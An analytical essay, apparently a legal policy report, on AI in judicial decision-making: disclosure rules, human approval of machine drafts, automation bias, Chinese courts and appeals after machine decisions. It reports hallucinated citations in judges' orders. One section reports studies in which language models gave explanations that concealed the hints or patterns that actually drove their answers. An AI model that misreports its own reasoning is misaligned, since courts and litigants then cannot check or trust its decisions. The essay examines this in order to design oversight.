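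Invented citations are one such defect. En Línea Noticias' *Alucinaciones de la IA* reports that an appeal court in Azul, in Buenos Aires province, annulled a family judge's refusal to award a legal officer his fees. The judge had relied on a passage of scholarship and a 2019 ruling that neither the court library nor his staff could find. His court blamed a "web error", but the appeal judges concluded that he had misused AI. If the AI had instead left an important document out of a summary, the published reasons might have looked normal.

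Two US federal judges withdrew error-filled orders in July 2025. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholder case against the drug company CorMedix contained invented quotations and misreported the results of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes named people who were not parties and misquoted the law. The parties' lawyers found the errors. The judges explained the errors only in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley had written to them. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, a law clerk in Wingate's had used the search tool Perplexity, and both drafts had gone out without the usual checks.

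A duty to disclose only judges' own use of AI might not have led to disclosure in either American case. Courts would also have to require interns and clerks to record their use, so that judges know what to disclose.

### What judges have to disclose

The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales focuses on using AI carefully rather than on disclosing its use. Judges must check the accuracy of anything an AI tool gives them before they rely on it, and must not enter private or confidential information into a public chatbot. They do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so McNall disclosed more than he had to. That exemption makes sense for a judge's preparation but would make little sense for a decision made by a machine, because the machine would be doing all of the judging.

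Colombia's rule is much more demanding. Judges must tell the parties during the case that they have used AI, explain why they needed it and what prepared them to use it properly, and describe the system's abilities and limits. They must also disclose the data they used and where it appears in the decision, and explain fully and understandably any reasoning that involves AI. This is meant to give the parties an effective chance to contest the result.

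Giammalva Bonfigli notes in *Copiar y pegar* that the Colombian court and the Esquel appeal court both relied on the right to a judge designated in advance by law. The Colombian judge had disclosed his use of AI, and his decision stood. But the Esquel judge had not disclosed his, which was one of the main reasons the appeal court annulled his decision.

| Rule | What it gives a party |
|---|---|
| England and Wales, guidance of October 2025 | Generally no account of how the judge prepared the judgment |
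| Chubut, ruling of March 2026 | Reasons that an appeal court can review, but no list of the judge's tools |
| Colombia, T-323 of 2024 | Notice of the use, the reasons for it, the system's limits, the data and its place in the decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | Notice that a high-risk system is in use and, on request, an explanation of its role |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision, on request |

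Practice can differ even within one country. A protocol in the Argentine province of La Pampa requires judges and officials to identify documents they have prepared with AI, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *El STJ puso límites al uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026). A label is easy to add, but on its own it doesn't show which step the AI was used for or what instructions it was given.

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it does so. Article 86 lets a person ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither article is likely to help a litigant before December 2027, when the high-risk rules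 begin to apply to courts.

The GDPR already gives individuals a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient, the court said.

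The second specimen notice uses the same idea when it reports what happened after the court added a record of the phone call. But a litigant could not rely on the GDPR to get such a notice, because EU and national law can restrict Article 15 to protect judicial independence and court proceedings.

### Trade secrets and the *Loomis* case

Companies that sell decision software often refuse to reveal how it works, because competitors could copy it. American courts faced this problem long before language models. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included risk scores from a program called COMPAS. The program's maker kept secret how COMPAS weighed each factor, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the scores' accuracy.

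In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis because he could check the answers and public records used to produce his risk scores, and because the scores had not determined his sentence. But the court required future reports to warn judges that the company that made the scoring tool would not disclose its method, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about the treatment of minority defendants.

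Checking the inputs would have let Loomis correct a wrong number of arrests, but not find out whether the program gave arrests too much weight. Similarly, the warnings alert a judge to possible bias but give the judge no way to find out whether it affected this defendant.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* offers a better compromise by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the individual may see. The secret may also matter less when a language model decides the case, because a litigant could do very little with the billions of numbers inside the model. She could use the court's instructions and the list of documents, and the supplier doesn't have to own either. A court could make that a term of its contract and also insist on access for independent testers.

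### Tactical appeals and private deliberation

Disclosure also gives a losing party more to complain about. If the notice names version 3.1 and the court ran version 3.2, she might demand a new decision even though the result would have been the same. The Chubut court's requirement of real harm is useful here because it would let a court disclose in detail and still refuse to set aside a decision over a harmless error. If the court had kept poor records, though, it should have to show that the error was harmless.

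Disclosing the use of AI could help some people cheat. A Mr Elsbury noticed similar wording in HMRC's letters rejecting tax relief claims for research and development, and asked about its use of AI in those decisions. *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* (Craggs, 2025) reports that HMRC refused to confirm or deny whether it held the information, arguing that disclosure could help fraudulent claimants. A tribunal decided in 2025 that the public interest in transparency outweighed this risk. According to Pinsent Masons, HMRC had to confirm whether it held the information and then either supply it or give legal grounds for refusing.

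HMRC is a tax authority, but a court would face a similar risk, because a litigant who knows that a program looks for written records may be tempted to forge one. The court could keep its fraud checks confidential and still disclose the legal instructions and the documents in the case. Secrecy would not remove suspicion, since Elsbury began to suspect AI from the letters alone.

The Chubut court's concern for private deliberation is more persuasive when a human judge decides. A judge may ask a chatbot for the best arguments on each side, or test a view that she later abandons. If the parties could read every question, one might cite an exploratory question as proof of bias, and judges might stop testing their views. Telling the parties which tool the judge used and for which step, as McNall did, avoids most of this harm.

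When a machine has decided a case, the parties should get the court's full instructions to the machine and the full record. There is no judge whose private thinking needs protection, and the instructions work more like rules that apply to every case. People can normally read the rules that bind them. If the machine only helped a judge, a short description is usually enough.

### Why the written reasons may not be the real ones

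Ebrahimi Afrouzi objected that a model's written reasons may not be what produced its decision. If the model names the winner first, it can then write a justification for whichever side it named. Even if it writes the reasons first, something else in the prompt may have influenced both the reasons and the result.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023. They gave language models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for models that write out their reasoning. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models have replaced all of these and may reveal such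 influences more or less often.

The order of the documents or one party's more confident prose might influence a program's decision, but neither influence would appear in the judgment. A losing party would therefore learn more from the record of what the program received than from a longer explanation, because she or an expert could use the record to rerun the case many times with one thing changed.

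Such tests can only check for influences that somebody thinks of. They also have to be run on the model that made the decision, with the same settings. Suppliers regularly withdraw old versions, so a court would need a contract that keeps each version available at least until the deadline for appeals has passed.

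## Approval by a human judge before a decision is issued

A court can have a judge approve each of a machine's decisions to try to catch mistakes before they bind anyone. People often call this keeping a "human in the loop". The decision is machine-assisted if the judge checks the draft, but effectively machine-made if she signs it without checking, and the parties probably cannot tell which happened.

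The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Studies of American judges have found little sign of it, but those studies were of risk scores, which are much easier to ignore than a finished judgment.

### What the judge does with a draft

The program reads the claim, the defence and the documents, and drafts a judgment. A judge receives the draft with the file. She can accept the draft, change it, or reject it and decide the case herself, and nothing takes effect until she signs. The human arbitrator in the American Arbitration Association's system has much the same choices.

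Suppose the program drafts a judgment in the Cologne case that awards the garage only €500, because it found no record of the phone call. The draft is clear and cites the right provisions. But it does not mention the phone bill on page 14 of the file, which shows a six-minute call from the garage to the owner on the day of the repair. The judge can discover this omission only by reading the file, which is most of the work of deciding a case on paper.

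The judge can accept the draft with one click, but if she rejects it, she may have to spend an hour writing her own judgment. Even a conscientious judge with a full list of cases therefore has a reason to hope the draft is right.

### A thousand drafts

Vos finds it hard to separate making a decision from assisting with one, because AI can produce its "assistance" much faster than a judge can check it. In Sydney he imagined a judge presented with 1,000 decisions, and predicted that economic and time pressures would "inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations". He had also asked several chatbots whether machine-made decisions infringe the rule of law. All of them answered that such decisions might, but that machine-assisted decisions do not raise the same issues. Vos was not reassured, because a program that does legal research can usually also answer the question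 the judge has to decide.

A hypothetical example illustrates how strong the pressure could be. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong, and a judge catches 40% of the wrong ones by spending 2 minutes on each draft, or 80% by spending 20 minutes.

| Time per draft | Total time | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong decisions issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 hours | 0 | 50 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 20 | 30 |
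| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 40 | 10 |

The quick check is worthwhile because it prevents 20 mistakes in about a week of work. The thorough check prevents another 20 but takes 300 more hours of a judge's time, or 15 hours for each extra mistake prevented. If the average claim is worth £900, a ministry that considers only the money will probably choose the two-minute check. The 30 people who wrongly lose would disagree, but they don't decide how long the judge spends on each case.

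A more accurate program could make the judge less careful. If only 5 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong, she would read an average of 200 drafts for each mistake, and it would be hard to stay alert through the other 199. Fewer wrong decisions would be issued, but she might catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

### How judges respond to risk scores

The best evidence on judges and machine advice comes from American criminal courts. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on the risk-scoring tools that judges consult on bail, sentencing and parole. They conclude that these tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions, and find no evidence that judges rely on them too much.

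The first randomised field trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on nine factors. In a sample of 1,891 cases, judges received its recommendation in some, chosen at random, and decided the rest without it. They followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but seeing it made no significant difference to how often they were too strict with people who would not have reoffended, or too lenient with people who did.

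Judges would have reached many of the same decisions without the machine, so the 70% figure overstates their deference to it. Estimating a machine's influence requires comparing how often judges agree with it to how often they would have reached the same decisions on their own.

The judges were right not to follow the tool more often. In the researchers' comparison, the tool made more errors than judges working alone and recommended cash bail for more people who did not need it.

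Virginia has used a risk tool in sentencing since 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence declined over time. As Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) note in *JudgeGPT*, the tool reduced neither crime nor imprisonment, partly because of these departures. Judges were also more likely to follow a lenient recommendation for a White defendant than for a Black one, which shows that a human check can add bias as well as remove it. A later study of 27,357 Virginia drug cases from 2013 to 2022 found that the tool's recommendations reduced a disparity between men and women but created one that favoured White offenders.

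In a study of 62 bail judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. They seemed to give more weight to useful details, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of how a defendant would behave.

Laboratory experiments also found that an algorithm's advice had modest effects on people's predictions. In one, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. If a court's program became more accurate than its judges, some of the judges' corrections would probably make the program's decisions worse.

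### Why a draft judgment may be harder to resist

These findings are reassuring about risk scores, but they do not show that judges would check draft judgments properly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded studies of document generation from their review, so it does not test Vos's prediction.

Ignoring a risk score takes a judge no longer than following it, because she has to choose the bail or the sentence either way. But agreeing with a draft judgment is much quicker than disagreeing with it. The same judge could therefore overrule a risk score and yet sign draft judgments without reading them, even if she trusts machines equally in both cases.

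A draft judgment also includes the reasoning from the facts to the result. A bail judge who sees "high risk" next to a defendant's name still has to work out what to do about him, and may form her own view as she does so. A judge reviewing a draft has the reasoning already written for her, and the tests of language models showed that a well-organised analysis can still lead to the wrong outcome. She may also have no opinion of her own to compare with the draft if she has not yet read the file.

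Bail judges have a strong reason to think for themselves, because newspapers may name them if a defendant they release commits a serious crime. This may help explain why they resist lenient recommendations. A judge who fails to notice that an order to pay £900 is wrong is unlikely to face criticism, because few people will ever hear about it.

Many American judges edit drafts by their law clerks, and the decisions are still generally seen as the judges' own. But a judge chooses her clerk, can ask him why he left something out, and learns which mistakes he tends to make. A clerk also takes days to write a draft, whereas an AI system could give her 1,000 at once.

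A court could find out fairly easily which view is right by giving judges draft decisions in cases that have already been decided, some with a deliberate mistake, and comparing their decisions with those of judges who received only the case file. This would measure automation bias much more directly than another study of bail.

### Draft judgments in Chinese courts

Courts in China already use AI to draft judgments on a large scale. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a court in Shenzhen that was arguably the first in the world to use a language model systematically for this purpose. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them to produce the final judgment.

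This order is safer than the one Vos fears, because the judge commits to a result before she sees any draft. But it removes a useful check, since judges sometimes change their minds while writing, when they find they cannot justify the result they had in mind. A judge who leaves the writing to a model that can produce arguments for either side may never notice that her decision was weak.

Shenzhen's courts say the system has made them much faster. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. The system covers 85 procedures, from filing a case to preparing documents, and dozens of other cities will adopt it. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the system cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes.

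If a judge works 250 eight-hour days a year, 744 cases leave her about 2 hours and 40 minutes for each, including the hearing, down from about four hours the year before. The new average is still far more than two minutes, so it does not suggest that Shenzhen's judges simply sign whatever the system produces. But many simple cases could still get very little attention, and the court's figures measure only the speed of judgments, not their quality.

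Liu and Li expected judges to keep deciding first, but a more recent example makes this less certain. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) describes a judge in Kunshan, near Shanghai, who generated more than 70% of a draft judgment with one click after the hearing in a dispute with a property management company. She said that the draft's language needed work but that "the reasoning and outcome are highly satisfactory". If the system had proposed that outcome, it decided first and she approved its decision.

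Satterthwaite's worry about pressure on Chinese judges applies to Faxin, a national language model for legal work that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024. According to Ferrari and colleagues, Faxin alerts a supervisor whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and the records count towards the judge's performance review. In some other settings, a judge who disagrees with an AI ruling must explain why in writing. The parties see the final judgment but not the data or algorithms behind it.

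Requiring judges to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation is reasonable, because it may expose a judge who departs from normal practice out of prejudice. The problem is that judges who agree do not have to explain anything. A judge can blame the system if she follows a bad recommendation, but her supervisor has a record if she overrules a good one.

Official policy still treats AI as an assistant. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, said that AI must keep an "assistive" role and only judges can bear judicial responsibility. This could be unfair to judges, who are responsible for every mistake in the draft but may have it count against them if they correct one.

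### *Phillips v. Parlade*

An American case from August 2026 tested whether a litigant can sue a judge who leaves the decision to AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, had filed motions in a Nevada family court. He sued the judge, Mari Parlade, in federal court, claiming that she had "relied wholly on artificial intelligence" to rule on the motions.

American judges have absolute immunity from such lawsuits, even if they make a mistake, act maliciously or exceed their authority. The exceptions are nonjudicial acts and acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a judge who hands over all of her decision-making is no longer acting as a judge.

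The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the case. She reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that this one concerned a case before Parlade. Phillips had also cited no authority for the claim that using AI took Parlade outside her jurisdiction.

Navarro held only that Parlade would keep her judicial immunity even if, as alleged, she had used AI for her entire ruling. Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, points out that nothing in the decision supports the allegation. Navarro also did not hold that a judge may lawfully rely on AI for a whole ruling, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* makes clear.

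Judicial immunity is probably the right result, because if losing parties could sue a judge for not thinking hard enough, many would, and judges would spend their time defending themselves. But it also means American judges need not fear a damages claim if they sign drafts without reading them. In *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026), Volokh notes that a litigant can still appeal in the state courts or make a disciplinary complaint. Both routes are difficult for someone who only suspects the judge did not read the draft, because the signed judgment will look the same either way.

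### Making the check work

A court could require the judge to read the file and record a decision, with a sentence of reasons, before she sees the program's decision. Suppose that the judge and the program each get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, that every case has only two possible outcomes, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree in 95 cases, which the judge could look at again, and would both be wrong in only two or three. In practice their mistakes would overlap more, because a forged invoice, for example, can mislead both. Requiring the judge to decide first is the best protection against automation bias, but she still has to read every file, so the court saves only the time she would have spent writing.

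A court could plant errors to test whether judges are paying attention, much as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays. It could put 20 drafts with deliberate mistakes among the 1,000 and block them from being issued. If the judge caught 8, the court could estimate that she catches about 40% of such mistakes. With only 20 drafts, her true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 65%, so it would be better to combine results from many judges. The mistakes would also have to resemble real ones, because an invented statute is much easier to spot than a missing phone bill.

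Judges might object that such tests threaten their independence, especially if the justice ministry ran them. The judiciary could run the tests itself and use the results to set workloads, not to discipline individual judges. No court appears to have published results from a test like this, although it would cost little compared with building the system.

Limiting the number of drafts per judge addresses the time pressure. At 20 minutes each, a judge who spends six hours a day on drafts can check 18, so 1,000 would take her 56 working days. The limit gives her time to read the file but cannot make her do it. A government that had bought the system to save money would also be tempted to raise the limit whenever the backlog grew.

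Courts could also publish how often judges change or reject drafts. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because a judge who accepts every draft may be careless or may be receiving very good drafts, and a judge who wants to look diligent can change a few words. The figure becomes useful if other judges decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the drafts. If comparing their decisions with the drafts shows that 5% of the drafts reach the wrong result, and the court corrects the result in only 1% of cases, at least four-fifths of the wrong drafts are being issued as decisions.

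Combining planted errors with a caseload limit would probably work best. The errors would measure how well judges check drafts, and the court would lower the limit if judges missed too many of them. In cases where a mistake is hard to reverse, having the judge decide before seeing the draft would be worth the extra time.

If a court can spare only two minutes of a judge's time for each draft, it should call the decisions machine-made and tell the parties so. A quick check is still better than none, but a judge's signature suggests that the judge has considered the case. A losing party who believes this may accept a wrong decision they would otherwise have appealed.

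## Appeal to a human judge after a machine decision

If judges don't have time to check each machine decision before the court issues it, the court has to rely on appeals to correct mistakes. At Durham in 2025, Vos said that a machine's award of injury damages would be even more attractive to litigants if they could still appeal to a human judge. But appeals work only if people who have wrongly lost bring them and the judge has the power to correct the mistake. In small cases, the first condition is probably harder to meet.

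### What a right of appeal can mean

Suppose the garage in the Cologne dispute had submitted a note in which a mechanic wrote that the car's owner approved the extra work by phone. She says the call was only about when to collect the car. The program treats the note as accurate and orders her to pay the full €900. She admits she owes €500, so she appeals only the other €400.

| Design choice | What the owner gains | What it costs the court or the garage |
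|---|---|---|
| Rehearing instead of review | A judge decides what she agreed to on the phone | An appeal takes about as long as an ordinary small claim |
| Appeal as of right, without permission | A certain human decision on the merits | Judges spend time on hopeless appeals |
| No fee, or a refundable one | Appealing over €400 makes financial sense | More appeals and less income |
| A long time limit | Time to get advice and study the program's record | The garage waits longer for a final result |
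| Order suspended until the appeal ends | She keeps her money in the meantime | Debtors can appeal just to delay payment |
| Judge does not see the program's reasons at first | A fresh look at the evidence | The judge may miss a point that the program noticed |

English law currently takes the stricter option on most of these points. A party has 21 days to ask for permission to appeal and must obey the order in the meantime unless a court suspends it. These rules assume that a judge has already considered the case. If a program made the first decision and a judge then refused permission, the only human to look at the dispute would have considered whether the appeal had a real chance of success without deciding who was right.

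Even a modest fee can make a small appeal irrational. If the court charges €150 and the owner loses €100 in wages by attending, she gives up €250 for a chance to win €400. On average, she gains only if her chance of success is above 62.5%. If the court refunds the fee to people who win, a chance of about 45% is enough.

A court could deal with suspension by splitting the sum. The owner would pay the garage the €500 she admits she owes, and pay the disputed €400 to the court until the appeal ends. She would then have no reason to appeal merely to delay payment, and neither side would have to worry about the other becoming insolvent. The court would need an exception for people who cannot raise the money, who would otherwise lose their appeals before a judge heard them.

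### Findings of fact that no human has made

The choice between rehearing and review matters most when the parties disagree about what happened. As Vos noted at Durham, a court does not allow an appeal simply because it would have reached a different conclusion on the facts. Some appeals are narrower still, such as a homeless person's appeal against a housing officer's decision in England, which can be made only on a point of law. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Tomlinson and others (FC) v Birmingham City Council* (2010) that the judge in such an appeal cannot make fresh findings of fact and must accept the officer's conclusions about who was credible.

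Under either kind of appeal, the Cologne owner would probably lose. The judge would dismiss the appeal because the mechanic's note could support the program's finding, even if she might have believed the owner over the mechanic after hearing them both. The owner would then have to pay €400 because of a phone conversation that no human had independently assessed.

Appeal judges usually have good reason to defer to the first judge on the facts, because that judge watched the witnesses give evidence. That reason disappears if a program made the first decision from the same papers the appeal judge has. Deference also avoids the expense of rehearings and lets the winner know at some point that the case is over. But a court can meet these concerns by keeping rehearings short, without treating the program's view of the facts as if it were a judge's.

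For a claim of this size, the judge could rehear the case by reading the file and questioning both people by video for half an hour. The main danger is that parties would treat the machine's decision as a rehearsal. The garage could hold back its best document, see what the owner said and what influenced the program's decision, and produce the document on appeal. To prevent this, the court could require all evidence at the first stage and admit later evidence only for a good reason. It should probably be more lenient with people who had no lawyer and did not realise what would matter.

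### When a later court can cure a defective first decision

European human rights law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because officials and professional bodies often decide people's rights without being independent courts. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), two doctors challenged a medical association's disciplinary decisions. The Strasbourg court held that such a body need not itself meet the standards of Article 6 if its decisions can be challenged in a court that does meet them and has "full jurisdiction", meaning the power to decide both the facts and the law.

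The European Court of Human Rights has since applied this test flexibly. In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a council had ordered a Cheshire farmer to demolish two brick buildings, and a planning inspector agreed that they looked more like houses than barns. The inspector was not sufficiently independent, because a minister could take a case away from him. The High Court could consider only points of law. The European Court still found no violation. It took into account the subject of the decision, how the inspector had reached it and what the parties still disputed. The inspector's procedure had been fair and much like a court's, and the remaining dispute was about planning policy.

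The court also relied on Bryan no longer disputing the facts. This reasoning is a little circular, since he said he had dropped the point because the High Court had so little power to consider it. A litigant may give up a factual complaint about a machine's decision for the same reason.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006) reached the opposite conclusion. Tiga Tsfayo, who had come to Britain from Ethiopia and spoke poor English, failed to renew her housing benefit on time and lost £860. She said she had not known anything was wrong until her landlord took action over unpaid rent. She was disbelieved by a review board made up of councillors from the same council that would have had to pay part of the benefit. The High Court could overturn an irrational finding, but it could not hear her evidence again or decide for itself whether she was honest.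 The Strasbourg court found a violation because no tribunal independent of the council could have decided the central question.

*Tsfayo* and the Cologne dispute involved similar sums, and both depended on whom to believe. But the councillors in *Tsfayo* had a connection to one side, while a court's program should have none. The judgment does not require a rehearing of every disputed fact. The judges distinguished an earlier British case, *Runa Begum*, in which a housing officer's findings about an estate were only steps towards a broader judgment about suitable housing. Limited review might therefore be enough for a whiplash claim where the parties agree on the injury and dispute only how the tariff applies, but it would be much riskier where the program has decided that someone is lying.

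A more serious obstacle arises when the machine forms part of a court. *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned a Belgian investigating judge who had questioned a man about forgery and later sat as one of the three judges who convicted him. The government argued that any lack of impartiality did not matter because the man could appeal to a court whose impartiality he accepted. It cited *Albert and Le Compte* and *Öztürk v. Germany*, a 1984 case about an offence that German law treated as administrative.

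The court rejected this argument, saying that Article 6 applies primarily to courts of first instance and that countries add higher courts to give litigants more protection. The earlier cases had concerned disciplinary and administrative bodies outside the ordinary courts, so they could not lower the standard for "a proper court". If a program decided claims as part of a county court, a losing party could rely on the same reasoning.

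Lord Hoffmann's remarks in *Runa Begum*, quoted in *Tsfayo*, suggest that a government could not avoid *De Cubber* just by moving small claims out of the courts and into a separate automated service. He said that judges should decide disputes over private rights even if administrators could do so more cheaply or efficiently, and that an appeal does not make up for a first decision-maker's lack of independence. His view does not bind the Strasbourg court, but a claim for an unpaid repair bill is the kind of private dispute he meant.

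In *De Cubber*, the court accepted that a higher court can sometimes repair a violation, but the Belgian appeal court had not done so because it had not set aside the whole first judgment on that ground. An appeal judge who set aside the program's decision at the start and decided the case afresh would have a better chance of repairing the defect.

Parliament could go further and make the program's decision lapse as soon as either party rejects it, as a German payment order does when the debtor objects in time. The judge would then be the first tribunal to decide the dispute, so there would be no defect in an earlier decision to cure. This is probably the safest arrangement under Article 6. But anyone who lost could undo the decision with a one-line letter, so the program would save time only when the losing party accepted the result.

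The parties' consent could also affect how much review the law requires. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024), people can waive their right to a court in favour of arbitration if they do so freely and unequivocally, with minimum safeguards that reflect the importance of what they are giving up. Two parties who knowingly chose a machine might therefore also be able to accept limited review. This reasoning is less certain to apply to a machine used by a court, because people normally come before a court without having agreed to it.

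### How many mistakes remain after appeals

Even a full rehearing corrects nothing if nobody asks for it. The share of cases that end with the wrong outcome is:

e(1 − qs) + (1 − e)rw

Here e is the machine's error rate, q is the chance that the loser appeals a wrong decision, and s is the chance that the appeal corrects it. Similarly, r is the chance that the loser appeals a right decision, and w is the chance that the judge reverses it. The first part of the formula counts the mistakes that remain, and the second counts the new ones that appeals create.

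The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases with invented values of 8% for e, 25% for q, 80% for s, 10% for r and 5% for w.

| | Machine was wrong | Machine was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 920 | 1,120 |
| Outcomes the judge changes | 160 | 46 | 206 |
| Wrong final outcomes | 640 | 46 | 686 |

Judges hear 1,120 appeals, but wrong outcomes fall only from 800 to 686, or about one fewer for every ten appeals. Three-quarters of the people who wrongly lost never appealed, so even an excellent appeal judge cannot help them.

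If human judges would have decided 5% of these cases wrongly, the machine's error rate after appeals would match theirs only if people appealed against about 54% of its wrong decisions. This comparison favours the machine because it leaves out appeals against human judges. If parties appealed against human judges at the rates in the table, the human court's final error rate would be about 4.5%, and people would have to appeal against about 62% of the machine's wrong decisions for it to match that rate.

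The type of appeal also affects these figures. If a narrow review corrected only half of the wrong decisions that reached it, people would have to appeal against about 87% of all wrong decisions to lower the final error rate to 5%. Making the program more accurate may be easier than persuading so many people to appeal. If the program's own error rate fell to 5%, the final rate would be about 4.5% with no increase in appeals.

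### Who appeals

The 25% in the example is a guess. Courts can count appeals, but the real figure is hard to find because they can't count the wrong decisions that people accept without appealing.

By 2019, claimants had appealed to a tribunal against about 10% of the decisions that followed an assessment for Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit, and roughly seven in ten of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 70% figure cannot be applied to all the decisions. But it would be surprising if almost everyone with a good case had appealed. Tribunals have often attributed their different conclusions to what claimants said in person, which a program working only from documents would not have heard.

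Drivers in England appeal fewer than one in a hundred council parking penalties to the independent tribunals, although appeals are free. Most of the other drivers presumably parked illegally. But a driver can usually halve the penalty by paying within 14 days, and loses that discount by going to a tribunal, so someone with a good defence may sensibly pay £35 rather than risk paying £70. A court that offered a similar discount for accepting a machine's decision would get fewer appeals, and could easily mistake the low number for a sign that people were satisfied with the decisions.

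Fees can also deter people with good cases. The British government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for employment tribunal claims in 2013, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. The UK Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful in 2017 in a case brought by the union UNISON. The court noted that the proportion of successful claims fell after the fees came in, when it should have risen if the fees had mainly discouraged weak claims. These were first claims rather than appeals, but someone who has just lost before a machine has, if anything, more reason to doubt that paying again is worth it.

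The people most likely to need an appeal may be the least able to bring one. Tsfayo had legal help at her first hearing but could not appeal against the High Court's ruling because she was refused legal aid. She won in Strasbourg more than seven years after her dispute with the council began. Her legal costs there were about £25,000, in a case that started with £860 of lost benefit.

The European Court of Human Rights does not interpret Article 6 as requiring free legal aid in every civil dispute. Whether a state must provide it depends partly on what is at stake, how complicated the case is and how well the person can represent themselves. A court that used machines for small claims should therefore assume that most appellants will have no lawyer, and let them appeal by explaining in their own words what the program got wrong.

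Unequal use of appeals can introduce a bias that the machine did not have. Suppose that 400 of the 800 wrong decisions in the example go against individuals and 400 against companies. Individuals appeal 10% of theirs and companies appeal 40%, for the same total of 200 appeals. Judges then correct 32 mistakes for individuals and 128 for companies. That leaves 368 wrong decisions against individuals and 272 against companies.

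### The machine's answer as an anchor

A judge who knows what the program decided may find it hard to consider the case afresh. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for a first figure or answer to pull later judgments towards it. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested it on US federal magistrate judges in 2001 by asking them to set damages for a serious injury. Some of the judges first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth no more than $75,000. The request was plainly unfounded, but these judges awarded 29% less on average than the others.

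A program's award would come from a neutral source and include reasons, so it might influence a judge more than an opponent's absurd figure did. The bail studies are some evidence against this, because they found that risk scores had little effect on judges. Neither kind of study tested appeals from a machine's decision.

Courts are already concerned about judges who start with a view of the case. In *De Cubber*, the European Court of Human Rights thought that the accused could reasonably fear that a judge who had earlier investigated the case had a "pre-formed opinion", although it had no reason to doubt his impartiality. An appeal judge who reads the machine's finished judgment before the evidence could raise a milder version of the same concern.

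The judge could decide first and read the program's reasons afterwards, but she would still know who had lost, because the loser is the one appealing. In the example, the program was right in 82% of the cases that went to appeal. A judge who noticed this might start to assume that each new appellant was probably wrong, which would make her less likely to correct a mistake.

A court could hide from its judges which side had appealed and mix in some cases where nobody had. If it added 300 randomly chosen unappealed cases to the judges' lists, they should find about 20 that the program decided wrongly, given the example's error rates. The court could tell those parties and give them more time to appeal. It would also learn roughly how many people accept wrong decisions, which it couldn't learn by counting appeals.

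### New law from fewer cases

Vos's concern about the law's development depends partly on which cases still reach judges. At Durham, Vos asked what would happen if two machines gave opposite answers. An appeal court could choose between them, but only if somebody appealed. Small claims set no precedents, but over time appeal courts would see fewer new problems, and lawyers would have fewer recent rulings to rely on as everyday life changed.

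The cases that did reach judges might also be unrepresentative. An insurer that expects to lose an appeal on a point affecting thousands of claims can avoid a ruling by paying the claimant in full. The claimant has no reason to refuse. The insurer can let the appeals where its case is strongest go ahead, and the resulting precedents will tend to favour it.

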